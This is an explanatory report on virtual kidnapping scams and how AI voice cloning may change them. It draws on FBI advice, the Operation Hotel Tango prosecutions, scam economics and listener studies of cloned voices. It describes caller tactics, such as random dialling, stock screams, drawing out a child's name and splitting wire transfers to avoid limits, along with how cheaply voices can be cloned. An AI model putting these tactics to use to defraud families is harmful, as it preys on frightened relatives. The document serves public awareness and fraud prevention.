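# Virtual kidnapping scams as a precedent for AI voice-cloning fraud: what the record says about family code words and call-back checks

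## Fake kidnapping calls, cloned voices and the checks families are told to use

Virtual kidnapping is extortion, usually by telephone, in which a caller convinces someone that a relative has been kidnapped and demands a ransom. Nobody has taken the relative, who is typically at work or school and knows nothing about the call. The person told to pay is the *target*, and the relative is the *supposed hostage*.

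In 2015 a man phoned Valerie Sobel in Los Angeles, claimed to have her daughter's finger and asked whether she wanted the rest of her daughter in a body bag. Sobel followed his directions through the streets and wired $4,000. Her daughter was fine and puzzled by her mother's frantic messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017). In May 2026 a man told Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, that a Mexican drug cartel had her 37-year-old daughter, and played her the sound of a woman crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 before she phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day.

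The two calls are nearly the same. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) attributes the second to artificial intelligence, but the evidence it gives is that the mother recognised the voice. Sobel was also sure she had heard her daughter's voice. She believed the callers had obtained it, perhaps from her daughter's voicemail, and altered it, as Jablon (2017) reported in *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise*.

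A real kidnapper holds a person, so he can wait for the ransom and supply *proof of life*, which is evidence that the hostage is alive and in his hands, such as a photograph or an answer that only the hostage could give. A virtual kidnapper holds no one and relies on the target's belief, which lasts only until somebody finds the relative. An FBI bulletin, reproduced by the University of Utah in *Virtual kidnapping scams on the rise*, says the callers need a quick ransom "before the scheme falls apart". Virtual kidnappers can still fake proof of life. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) describes criminals who alter photographs from social media and sometimes send them as timed messages, which gives the target little time to study them.

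Virtual kidnapping is closely related to the *family emergency scam*, in which someone poses as a family member, or speaks for one, who urgently needs money after an arrest, an accident or similar trouble. This is also called the grandparent scam or distress scam; the FBI used "distress scam" in its report on 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. In *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describes the usual version, in which a "grandson" is in trouble, sometimes with a fake lawyer, police officer or doctor to back him up, and the target is asked to keep the matter secret. A virtual kidnapper instead threatens to kill someone and forbids the target to hang up. Both frauds fail if the target reaches the real relative in time, and both can use an imitation of that relative's voice,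 so evidence about one often bears on the other. It does not transfer automatically, because a grandparent worried about bail money is under less pressure than a parent who has just heard a scream.

### From Spanish-language calls to cloned voices

Virtual kidnapping is much older than AI voice cloning. ATTN's *What to Do If You Get a Call That Your Child Has Been Kidnapped* quotes Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, as saying the scam had long been common in parts of Latin America and Asia, particularly Mexico, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines. In 2017 the FBI said that US law enforcement had known of it for at least two decades, and that it had once been limited to Mexico and the Southwest border states. *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller* (Jakobs, 2017) repeated that account.

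The calls also reached people far from the Mexican border. *Kidnapping goes 'virtual' in New York* (Dawn, 2015) reported that in January 2015 the FBI and the New York police warned of hundreds of cases in the previous year, many of them among Hispanic residents. Language probably limited the scam more than distance did. According to the FBI's account in the Star-Telegram, the calls that its Los Angeles investigators tracked between 2013 and 2015 came from Mexico and went to Spanish speakers. Callers had also begun to target particular professions. In the summer of 2014, doctors in Houston and in four Texas towns on or near the border reported calls to the FBI.

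In 2015 the calls started coming in English, to numbers dialled more or less at random. In July 2017 federal prosecutors brought the first US indictment for the scheme, against a Houston woman whom they accused of collecting ransoms. The Justice Department's *Texas Woman Charged in Virtual Kidnapping Scheme* (2017) notes that the indictment used the phrase "virtual kidnapping for ransom". By then there was also a standard set of public warnings about the crime. The FBI agent who led the investigations told Kushner (2022), for *We Have Your Daughter*, that the callers generally used a generic recording of a young woman pretending to be a captive. The scheme therefore did not depend on imitating a particular person.

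A *voice clone* is computer-generated speech that sounds like a particular person, made from a sample of that person's real voice. Arshad cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio produced a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. A scammer can play a *recorded clip* of cloned speech into the call or use a *live clone*, which can answer the target's questions.

US officials connected voice cloning with family scams early. When FTC staff announced a workshop for January 2020, they imagined a grandfather hearing a recognisable voice say that his grandchild was in the hospital and needed money. The FTC's page on the workshop, *You Don't Say* (2020), names grandparent scams among the frauds that cloning might make harder to spot. At that point the agency was describing a risk. It warned the general public in March 2023, with the instruction "Don't trust the voice".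 By 2026 the FBI was describing cloned voices as part of virtual kidnapping as well, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. These dates show when officials thought the danger worth announcing, not how often callers use cloned voices.

### The FBI's older advice and what each step relies on

Advice to families matters a great deal in this crime because the police can seldom reach the callers. Most of them phone from Mexico, many from inside prisons, and the money leaves the country by wire. Gene Kowel, then acting head of the FBI's criminal division in Los Angeles, saw education as the key. "We are not going to arrest or charge our way out of this problem," he told reporters in 2017.

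The FBI gave its advice in several versions before voice cloning became a public worry. One of the earliest with a firm date appears in Click2Houston's *'Virtual kidnappers' targeting Houstonians in fraud scheme to wire money* (2014). The FBI's Houston office advised people to stay calm, slow things down, and not share information about the family. It told them to ask to speak to the supposed hostage, listen carefully to the voice, and ask questions only the relative could answer. It also advised them to try to call or locate the relative, and to ask for the relative to call back from their own cellphone.

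The version that the University of Utah copied goes further. It opens by saying that in most cases the best course is to hang up. For those who stay on the line, it suggests asking for something like a pet's name, and warns against calling out the relative's name, since a caller who has dialled at random can learn it that way. It recommends stalling, for instance by repeating the demand and claiming to write it down, and tells people not to agree to a ransom, by wire or in person. A third version, *'Virtual Kidnapping' Terrorizes People Across the U.S.*, published by AARP, the American organisation for older people, adds that the target can try to reach the relative from another phone while the caller is still talking. If the caller will not put the relative on, the target can ask what car the relative drives.

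The printed lists give seven or eight tips in no particular order and mix different kinds of protection. Some tips depend on how the voice sounds, some on what the caller knows, some on which line the relative answers, and some on whether the family sends money. These differences matter because a cloned voice affects some protections more than others.

| What the step relies on | The FBI's older advice | What a cloned voice does to it |
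|---|---|---|
| **Voice**: does it sound like the relative? | Ask to speak to the relative; listen carefully to the voice | Attacks it directly, since the sound is exactly what a clone copies |
| **Knowledge**: can the caller supply something only the relative should know? | Ask a question such as a pet's name; ask what car the relative drives | Only indirectly: a clone copies sound and not memory, but a target who believes the voice may never ask |
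| **Line**: who answers when the target contacts the relative separately? | Phone, text or message the relative; ask for a call from the relative's own phone | Only indirectly: a clone on one call does not answer the relative's phone, but a convinced target may not dial |
| **Payment**: does any money move? | Do not agree to pay, by wire or in person | Only indirectly: the transfer works as before, but a stronger belief makes paying more likely |

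A few steps fit more than one row, or none. Asking to speak to the relative is a voice check if the target only listens, and becomes a knowledge check once the target asks a question. Staying calm and pretending to write things down don't test anything, but they give the target time for the steps that do. Keeping quiet about the family protects the knowledge check, because a target who has already said a daughter's name can't later treat the name as proof.

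There is also a tension in the advice between staying on the line and hanging up. Voice and knowledge checks happen during the call, when the caller sets the pace and can shout, threaten or cut the "hostage" off. Contacting the relative means hanging up, using a second phone or getting someone else to do it, and the caller has usually forbidden all of these. Captain William Hayes of the Los Angeles police told residents in 2017 to hang up and contact the child at once. On its current page about family emergency scams, the FTC also recommends hanging up, with a question as the fallback for people who aren't comfortable doing that.

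One warning sign the FBI listed is that the call does not come from the supposed hostage's phone. But scammers can make a false number or name appear on the recipient's phone, which is called *caller ID spoofing*. AARP describes a Los Angeles woman whose screen showed her sister's name, number and photo when the caller was a man she didn't know, demanding money. A *call-back check* therefore means that the target contacts the relative on a number the target already knows before doing what the caller demands. Asking the "hostage" to call from his or her own cellphone is a weaker check, because the target still has to judge whether an incoming call is real.

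Official advice since 2023 has kept most of this but dropped the FBI's earlier instruction to listen carefully to the voice. The FTC now tells people to disregard the voice, even if it sounds like family. The call-back check has become a higher priority, and the FBI's December 2025 announcement told people always to try to contact the relative before considering any ransom. The FTC's page still recommends a *personal question*, which only the real relative should be able to answer and which nobody has agreed on beforehand, such as where the person spent last Thanksgiving. The FBI now also recommends a *code word*, a word or phrase that a family agrees on in advance and that a caller must give to be believed. The three older versions of the FBI's list did not include one. The code word belongs in the knowledge row, but the family chooses this secret on purpose instead of hoping that a personal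 fact has stayed private.

How much any check is worth can be put as a number. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times likelier that result is if the emergency is real than if it is fake. It multiplies the odds that the target started with:

odds of a real kidnapping after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the target knowing no more than before. Figures that Hayes gave in 2017 offer a rough guide to the starting odds. The Los Angeles police had received more than 250 reports of virtual kidnappings in two years, compared with 10 to 15 real kidnappings for ransom in a typical year, some of them by family members or acquaintances. That is about ten fake cases for every real one, and probably more, since many fake calls go unreported.

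Suppose, with invented figures, that a parent would recognise a real daughter's voice on such a call 90 times in 100, and would mistake a stranger's sobbing for hers 18 times in 100. Recognising the voice then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds that the kidnapping is real from one to ten to one to two. It is still more likely fake than real, but a parent could understandably act before finding out. If the caller instead has a clone that the parent would mistake for her 90 times in 100, the ratio falls to 1, and the voice should not change the parent's estimate at all, though it will. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies voice and persuasion, told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. A clone can do that even when recognising the voice is no evidence that the call is real.

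The same arithmetic applies to a right answer about the dog, a missing code word, or a daughter who picks up her own phone, but here the figures depend on how people and callers behave, so they need evidence. The FBI's older lists don't count how often any step stopped a payment. They offer useful advice from investigators who had heard many of these calls, but the crying in those calls usually came from a stranger. The remaining questions are which checks have a record of their own in cases, official counts or experiments, and whether that record still holds when the voice on the line sounds like the daughter's.

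## How a fake kidnapping call gets money, step by step

Any check on a caller has to happen during the call, and the caller tries to prevent it. The best-documented calls date from 2015, when prisoners in Mexico phoned American families and claimed to hold their children. The FBI investigated them as Operation Hotel Tango. The case agent, Erik Arbuthnot, said in AARP's podcast interview *FBI Officials Discuss Virtual Kidnappings* that the initials stand for "hostage taking".

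The investigation led to Yanette Rodriguez Acosta, the Houston woman whom a grand jury indicted in 2017. Acosta collected ransom money in Texas, took a cut and sent the rest to Mexico. She pleaded guilty to two conspiracy charges in February 2018, and that September a federal judge sentenced her to 88 months in prison. She had named the caller as Ismael Brito Ramirez, an inmate in Mexico City. Ramirez had moved to the United States as a child and learned English at school in Houston before the US deported him. Prosecutors charged him in 2018. Other families' accounts fill some gaps in the court record. Their callers followed much the same routine, though they may have had no connection to Ramirez.

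### The number and the scream

According to Jakobs, the inmates began by looking up an area code and dialling prefix on the internet, then rang the numbers in sequence. Spanish-speaking gangs had already worked this way. International Business Times' *Virtual Kidnappings* describes a ring that took nearly $500,000, mostly from people in the Washington, D.C., area. Daniel Page, a Homeland Security investigator, compared its members to professional telemarketers with a script. Ramirez's advantage was his American English, which let him target any household in the country. The police first noticed a surge of English-language calls in area code 310, which covers Beverly Hills.

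At this stage the caller needs a smuggled phone and a lot of time. Arbuthnot found inmates standing in hallways with headphones on, dialling, rather than the prison call centre he had imagined. He estimated that a prisoner took in about $10,000 a month, which is little for the hours by the standards of criminals outside prison but a lot for an inmate.

The scam starts when the target answers the phone. The attempt ends if nobody picks up or if the person who does has no child. AARP reported that one caller reached a US Forest Service employee on a government cellphone and said he had the employee's daughter and wanted $10,000. The employee had no daughter and alerted the authorities.

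Next, the caller plays a recorded scream. The inmates got girlfriends, friends or relatives in the United States to record something like "Help me, Mommy!" in English, and reused the recording on call after call. It worked partly because it was hard to make out. Wendy Mueller, of Leesburg, Virginia, kept asking the sobbing woman on her phone to calm down because she couldn't understand her, according to Fox 5 DC's *Va. mother victimized in virtual kidnapping scam*. A Beverly Hills mother told Kushner much the same about her own call. Screaming distorts a voice, and a parent who catches only a few words has to fill in the rest, including whose voice it is.

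A fake kidnapping call can keep a parent on the line even when the parent doesn't recognise the voice. O.C. Smith, a Los Angeles police sergeant, was driving on a freeway when he heard a recording of a woman screaming "Daddy". He did not recognise the voice, but told Jablon that he couldn't take the risk that it was his daughter. He flagged down police officers while bargaining the ransom down from $1 million to $350, and he never paid. The officers confirmed that his children were safe at school.

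### The name

A caller who dials at random doesn't know the child's name, but in many of the 2015 calls the parent unknowingly supplied it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Woman Sentenced in Virtual Kidnapping Extortion Scheme*, a gasping voice called for "mom" or "dad", and the parent often responded with the child's name. A man then came on the line and used that name when he claimed to have the child.

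Another father's account, in NBC San Diego's *Victim of Virtual Kidnapping Recounts Harrowing Effort To Pay Child's Ransom*, shows how naturally a parent can reveal a child's name. "It sounded like my little girl, and I said my daughter's name," he recalled. The caller told him that he had kidnapped her and asked what her life was worth.

The parent mistakes hearing the name back for proof, because few people remember exactly what they blurted out in the first seconds of a call like this. The caller can get other details the same way. Kushner writes that a caller who has a surname or an address can look the family up online while he talks, then mention a workplace, a church or the name of a second child.

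A parent who answers the scream with "Who is this?" gives a random caller no name to use. This protects less against a caller who has researched the family, but the research can be wrong. Kathie Gross, a mother in Orange County, California, heard what she took to be her daughter Jordan. The man who came on next knew Gross's full name but said, "We have him," apparently because he had a name on a list and "Jordan" could be a boy or a girl. Gross says in AARP's *Scammers Use Fear in Virtual Extortion Scams* that the wrong pronoun and what she knew of the school's security persuaded her to hang up and call the school.

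### Keeping the target on the line

Once the parent believes the story, the caller has to keep them on the phone and occupied until the money has moved. In the Acosta case, the callers threatened to beat, rape or kill the child if the call ended. Many parents stayed on speakerphone for hours while they drove to banks and to Western Union and MoneyGram counters. In *Mexican National Charged in Fake Kidnapping Ransom Extortion Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleged that the threats were meant to stop Ramirez's targets from contacting the child or the police.

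The speakerphone also lets the caller hear what is happening around the target. Mueller's caller had her carry the phone in her purse into every bank and shop so he could hear whether she asked for help. He claimed to have hacked the phone and said he would know if she took a wrong turn. The San Diego father was on his call for 13 hours. The caller made the father call him "son" in front of other people and learned the family's home address by listening in.

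The targets supplied most of the information that made these callers seem to be watching them. A New Jersey software engineer, whom Kushner calls Richard Mendelstein, had to name each street as he passed it. A caller with a map can then give directions as if he knew the town, and this apparent knowledge frightened Mendelstein.

The caller's hold on the target is weaker than it feels, because a person can send messages while on a call. Mueller had driven around northern Virginia for six hours when a text from her daughter appeared on her phone. She typed "Are you okay?" and her daughter replied "Yeah, why?" The San Diego father used his iPad to ask for help on Facebook, and his wife called 911.

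Mendelstein's case shows that the person on the phone with the caller has to learn the truth, not just someone else in the family. His wife rang their daughter, who was safe at university, and then saw her on a video call. But the caller had told Mendelstein not to take calls or read texts, and he obeyed. By the time he read his messages and learned that his daughter was fine, he had already wired the money to Mexico City.

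### The payment and the permission to call

Most demands in the Hotel Tango calls were for $2,000 or less, because legal restrictions made it harder to wire larger amounts to Mexico. A small sum also suits a caller in a hurry because a frightened parent can raise it the same day. Callers who wanted more sometimes had the target send several transfers. Mueller's caller had her keep each one below $2,000 and address them all to the same person.

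The alternative was cash, which brought in larger sums but removed the scheme's main protection, because someone had to collect the money in person in the United States. Courthouse News' *Woman Arrested in 3-State 'Virtual Kidnapping' Scheme* describes a September 2015 call to a parent in The Woodlands, a wealthy community near Houston. The caller said the daughter had seen something she shouldn't have, and demanded $15,000. He asked for $2,000 by wire and the rest as a cash drop in Houston, and threatened to cut off the daughter's fingers if the parent refused. Arbuthnot recalled another Texas case, in which the target said that $25,000 was available in cash and the caller had the target leave it in a bin at an elementary school. The school's cameras recorded Acosta collecting the bag.

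The wire counter is the only place on the route where the target meets someone who isn't frightened. A clerk or a transfer limit can interrupt the payment there, which is partly why the caller forbids the target to talk.

Once the caller had confirmed the transfer or the drop, he told the parents they could now phone their child. He had delayed that call until they had paid because it would expose him. Sometimes he named a place where the child would supposedly be waiting, which presumably gave an accomplice time to collect the money.

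For some families this was the worst part. One couple went to a middle school where the caller had said they would find their son. He wasn't there and didn't answer his phone, so they searched nearby dumpsters for his body. By Arbuthnot's account he was at a pool party. Valerie Sobel, the Los Angeles mother who wired $4,000, also spent hours after the payment calling her daughter, who didn't answer, according to the Los Angeles Times. The callers had no control over either child's phone, but the unanswered calls made their story more believable, and would have done so before the payment too.

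### Parents who were sure of the voice

Several people who had received these calls described them at Acosta's sentencing, Courthouse News reported. One woman said she heard her daughter's voice cry, "Mommy, mommy do whatever they want!" Her legs gave way and she fell to the floor. When she told the man she was getting sick, he said she had to listen or they would shoot her daughter.

Another witness, known in court as Victim No. 79, testified that she heard her son, then 13, tell her to do what the men wanted. The caller asked for $10,000. She offered him her jewellery, her car and herself. When she heard a scream, she believed the caller had cut off her son's fingers. Three years later she still had panic attacks and took medication for them.

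Neither child was on the line, and both mothers heard a stock recording. Even in 2022, Arbuthnot told Kushner that kidnappers could start using deepfaked voices but had not yet done so. The testimony can't show what share of parents a generic scream convinces, because it comes from people who believed the call. Those who thought the voice was wrong mostly hung up and had little to tell a court. The testimony does show that a generic scream can completely convince a parent, so a parent's certainty today is weak evidence that a caller used a cloned voice.

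### What a thousand calls bring in

The investigation identified more than 80 victims in California, Minnesota, Idaho and Texas. Not all of them paid, but together they lost more than $87,000. According to the Justice Department, two victims who made cash drops in Houston paid about $28,000 in total. If the $87,000 includes those drops, the other 78 or so lost about $59,000, an average of roughly $750 each, including those who paid nothing.

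The indictment covers a shorter period and lists 39 people whom Ramirez called between 20 August and 21 October 2015. He must have called more, because someone dialling in sequence could call 39 numbers in a morning. The list is closer to a record of the people who believed him and whose calls investigators could trace. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *San Pedro Man Extradited to Face Charges*, prosecutors alleged that another inmate, Julio Manuel Reyes Zuniga, ran a similar scheme from a prison outside Mexico City. They counted at least 30 people who paid between September 2015 and June 2018.

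None of these counts includes the failures. Arbuthnot told Jakobs that most people soon found out that the child was at home or at school, or sensed a scam and hung up. The fraud worked only when people answered, "they had a daughter, and she was not home". Each of those conditions removes most or many of the calls that passed the one before, so the caller's income is a product:

payers = numbers dialled × share answered × share of those with a child out of sight × share of those who pay

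Suppose a prisoner dials 1,000 numbers, 40% of people answer, 25% of those have a child who is out of sight at that moment, and 3% of those parents pay $1,000 each. With these inputs, which are invented for illustration, 400 people answer, 100 of them have a child they can't see, and 3 pay, so the calls bring in $3,000.

Arbuthnot's rough figure was 100 calls that fail completely for every one that succeeds. At that rate, 1,000 calls would produce about ten payers if he meant every number dialled, or about four if he meant only answered calls. The lower figure is close to the example. His estimate of $10,000 a month also fits. To earn that much at $3 per number dialled, a prisoner would need to make about 3,300 calls a month, or 110 a day. That is about nine an hour for the inmates Arbuthnot described, who phoned 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

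Because the caller's income depends on how many people he calls as well as how many pay, warnings can protect a family without ending the crime. If publicity halved the share of parents who pay, his income per call would also halve, but he could make up the difference by dialling twice as many numbers, since a failed call takes him a minute or two.

A voice clone affects the last factor, the share who pay. It may persuade parents who would have noticed that the scream wasn't their child's, though experiments are needed to show how often people can tell the difference. But a clone doesn't help with calls to random numbers, because the caller must first choose a family and find the parent's phone number, the child's name and a sample of the child's voice. Some callers already did part of this work without AI. Captain Hayes of the Los Angeles police said in 2017 that most calls were random but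 some scammers had researched their targets on social media.

Researching the family also lets a caller choose a time when the child is likely to be out of sight, such as a school day or a trip abroad. The table below compares the two methods, again with invented figures.

| | Random number, stock scream | Chosen family, cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer | 40% | 40% |
| Share of those with the child out of sight | 25% | 75% |
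| Share of those who pay | 3% | 15% |
| Payment | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average income per call | $3 | $45 |

The clone accounts for a fivefold rise, from $3 to $15 per call, and better timing accounts for a further threefold rise. If a random call takes two minutes on average, not counting the hours spent with people who pay, a targeted call earns more per minute only if it takes less than 30 minutes, including research. With the clone but no better timing, the limit is ten minutes.

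Several things could raise that limit. A caller who has prepared for one family can ring again if nobody answers, and can ask for more money if he knows the family has it. Software that finds the samples and matches children to parents would reduce the preparation. Prisoners are also unusually willing to spend time on a scam. Kushner wrote that a caller would need free software, a Google search and time to make a deepfake, and that virtual kidnappers already had plenty of time.

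## What a cloned voice adds to the call

The 2015 callers convinced parents with a stranger's recorded scream. A cloned voice helps a caller only if it is more convincing than that scream, so it matters how much listeners can tell about a person from a scream. Psychologists have found that they can tell something, but much less than from speech.

### Why a stranger's scream can pass for a daughter's

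In *Do human screams permit individual recognition?* (2019), Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules played pairs of screams to 104 volunteers at Emory University, most of them undergraduates, and asked whether each pair came from one person or two. Excluding some easy pairs, in which the second scream was a stretched or shortened copy of the first, the volunteers were right 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the screams came from two different people matched for sex, rough age and apparent emotion, the volunteers took them for one person in 29% of trials.

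The d′ ("d-prime") score is a standard measure of how well listeners separate two kinds of sound. It is 0 when they can't tell the sounds apart and rises as they improve. Listeners scored 1.4 for the screams and 3.5 in an earlier experiment of the same kind that used a spoken vowel.

The volunteers also had an easier job than a parent would, because they compared two clean recordings played two seconds apart through headphones, while a parent has to compare one scream heard over a phone with a memory. Most of the screams came from actors, and one actor's screams may resemble each other more than one person's real screams do.

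Real emotion probably makes the task harder. Lavan, Scott and McGettigan (2016), in *Impaired generalization of speaker identity*, ran a similar test with vowels, deliberate laughter and spontaneous laughter. Listeners were significantly worse at telling speakers apart by their spontaneous laughter, and they couldn't match a laugh to a vowel. In a second experiment, listeners who knew the speakers did better throughout, but spontaneous laughter and pairs of a laugh and a vowel lowered their scores about as much as everyone else's. *Human Voices Are Unique, But We're Not That Good at Recognizing Them*, the researchers' account for general readers, reprinted by Neuroscience News, reports 46 listeners and five speakers. The listeners who knew the speakers were students who had attended their lectures, so they knew the voices far less well than a parent knows a child's.

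Parents can do better than this with sounds they hear every day. Engelberg and colleagues cite research in which mothers and fathers told their own baby's cries from those of other babies. But few parents have heard a grown daughter scream in terror, and knowing how someone talks doesn't fully carry over to the other sounds they make. *Flexible voices*, a review of this research by Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018), describes an experiment in which listeners heard people they knew speak in falsetto for as long as 15 seconds and identified the speakers barely better than chance.

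The same review describes a sorting task with 30 short clips of two people from a television show. Listeners who had never seen the show thought they heard between four and nine people, and those who knew the voices heard three or four. These listeners mistook one person for several, while the parents in 2015 mistook a stranger for their own child. Expectation probably explains the difference. A parent knows that terror changes a voice, and if a real daughter's scream would often sound wrong too, a scream that sounds wrong is weak evidence of a fake. Sergeant Smith, the Los Angeles police officer on the freeway, didn't recognise the scream he heard but kept bargaining. None of these experiments gave listeners a particular person to expect, so they can't show how strong the effect of expectation is.

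A clone therefore makes a scream little more convincing. It helps the scammer more when the supposed hostage talks, because listeners are good at telling a stranger's voice from a relative's in ordinary speech. A clone lets the fake hostage speak clearly and still sound like the daughter.

### What cloning software needs and produces

Early voice-cloning software relied on small sets of studio recordings, while newer systems need only a few seconds of a new voice, according to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026). In a series of research contests, listeners judged whether each entry's output came from the person it imitated. They said it did for 70% of the best entry's samples in 2016, 80% in 2018 and nearly all in 2020, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (Barrington, Barua and colleagues, 2023).

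Voice-cloning software works in one of two ways. In text-to-speech, someone types the words and the program reads them aloud in the cloned voice. In voice conversion, someone speaks, and the program changes the sound of the voice but keeps the words, the accent and the pronunciation. A recorded clip can come from either method.

Voice conversion also lets an impostor speak live in a cloned voice if it runs fast enough. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) count a system as real-time if speech takes no more than a second to get from the impostor's microphone to the listener's speaker, since a longer delay might make the listener suspicious.

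A scammer who uses a recorded clip of a cloned voice can make several versions and keep the best one, as researchers do when they prepare clones for experiments, but the clip can't answer a question. A live clone lets the scammer answer, but the scammer can't correct the audio before the victim hears it, and the phrasing is still the scammer's own.

*Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), the FBI's first notice to describe cloned relatives in detail, mentions "short audio clips" of a loved one in a crisis. The call to Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez would fit that description. She heard her daughter say that she loved her, was sorry and was scared, "and then they just cut it off", she told ABC7 News in an interview that Arshad quotes. The man told Del Mastro not to speak. If the voice was a clone, it didn't have to respond, so a clip would have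 been enough. The 2015 callers used their stock screams in the same way.

Commercial services have made cloning cheap. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democrats received a recording that imitated President Biden and told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who produced the audio received $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

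In March 2025 Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, published an assessment of six voice-cloning products, which Arshad summarises. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let its researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. They had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and users only had to tick a box declaring a legal right to the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

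The assessment describes the products as they were in early 2025. Some later evidence suggests the route remained open. In October 2026, Arshad still described cloning tools as often "just a checkbox away". *VIPBench* (2026), a collection of cloned voices for testing how listeners judge them, contains clones of 100 public figures, made from public recordings with a commercial system. The project had an ethics board's approval, however, and may have had the company's too.

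If a voice-cloning company required the speaker to take part in a consent check, a scammer who had only a clip from social media couldn't clone the voice there. He could still use a competitor without such a check or run free software on his own computer, and Sharma and colleagues write that such software has now reached state-of-the-art quality. Consent checks can make cloning less convenient, but a family can't count on them.

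### Whether listeners can hear a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant service, using two recordings of each person. In their first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, for 83% of the pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of the same person's voice, and for 11% of the pairs of real clips from two people with similar voices.

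In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones of them, each reading a single sentence. They labelled 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones "human". Their d′ was 0.10, too close to zero to count as an ability to tell them apart. Another fifty people, who also heard AI voices that weren't modelled on a specific person, labelled 72% of the real voices and 70% of the clones "human".

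Likelihood ratios show what these judgements are worth:

| What the listener decides | If the voice is real | If it is fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person", when the fake is a similar-sounding stranger (Barrington and colleagues) | 100% | 11% | 9 |
| "Same person", when the fake is a clone (Barrington and colleagues) | 100% | 83% | 1.2 |
| "Real voice", when the fake is a clone (Barrington and colleagues) | 67% | 39% | 1.7 |
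| "Human", when the fake is a clone (Lavan and colleagues, first group) | 62% | 58% | 1.1 |
| "Human", when the fake is a clone (Lavan and colleagues, second group) | 72% | 70% | 1.0 |

The first two rows matter most to a parent trying to tell whether the voice is their daughter's. The Los Angeles police figures give rough starting odds of one real kidnapping to ten fakes. If the only impostors were strangers with similar voices, recognising the daughter's voice would make a real kidnapping almost as likely as a fake. If every fake call used a clone, recognising it would improve the odds only to about one to eight.

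These ratios come from calm speech in good conditions. Barrington's clips averaged about five seconds, and most were scripted sentences. Lavan's came from a standard passage about rainbows, and Lavan's team cut background noise and breaths from both the real recordings and the clones. That may have removed some of the cues people use to recognize a human speaker.

Listeners also judge a voice by the other voices they hear with it. In another of Lavan's experiments, fifty people heard the same 40 real recordings mixed only with the less convincing generic AI voices. They labelled 81% of the real recordings "human", compared with 62% when the other voices were clones. The researchers suspect that people who hear very good clones start to doubt every voice. If so, a public that knows about cloning may also doubt more real calls.

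Two 2026 papers also suggest that people can't reliably recognize AI voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. That sample is small, and the AI voices didn't imitate anyone in particular. *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review, concludes that listeners have some ability to detect synthetic speech but are too inconsistent for their judgment to be a reliable test of authenticity.

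Training may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, also from 2026, reports that brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes a modest success with short messages about how well AI reproduces regional accents, which made people less ready to assume that a voice was human. That wariness can be useful on the phone even if people hear no better than before.

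### Voices the listener knows

Parents might be better than strangers at detecting a clone of their child's voice because they have heard the child speak for years, but the evidence on familiar voices is mixed and mostly concerns celebrities.

In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 28 Spanish speakers classified 80 clips of about ten seconds each as natural or artificial. They were right 60% of the time overall and 75% for interviews in Spanish. Knowing the celebrity's voice made no significant difference in those interviews, with 77% correct for familiar voices and 74% for unfamiliar ones. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people that found a large benefit, with about 50% correct for unfamiliar voices and about 80% for familiar ones. In a preliminary result from CREST, a British research centre on security threats,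 participants did worse with the more famous voice. The 120 participants spotted 73% of AI clips that seemed to be of Linus Sebastian, who has a limited fan base, but only 63% of those that seemed to be of Donald Trump. One possible explanation, according to CREST, is that a well-known voice brings to mind everything the listener knows about the person, beyond the sound itself.

López-Jareño and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of their answers. After allowing for other factors, the odds of a correct answer were more than four times higher for people who were completely sure than for those who weren't sure at all. That link held for voices speaking the listeners' own language but was not clear for Japanese. The participants were also listening calmly for fakes. The mothers who testified at Acosta's sentencing had been just as certain about a stock recording.

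Fewer studies use voices that listeners know from their own lives. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for qualities such as trustworthiness, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the real recordings. People who knew the voice rated the clones the same or lower, and gave better ratings when a clone seemed more like the person. This suggests that friends notice flaws that strangers miss, but the study collected impressions and didn't test whether anyone could detect a clone.

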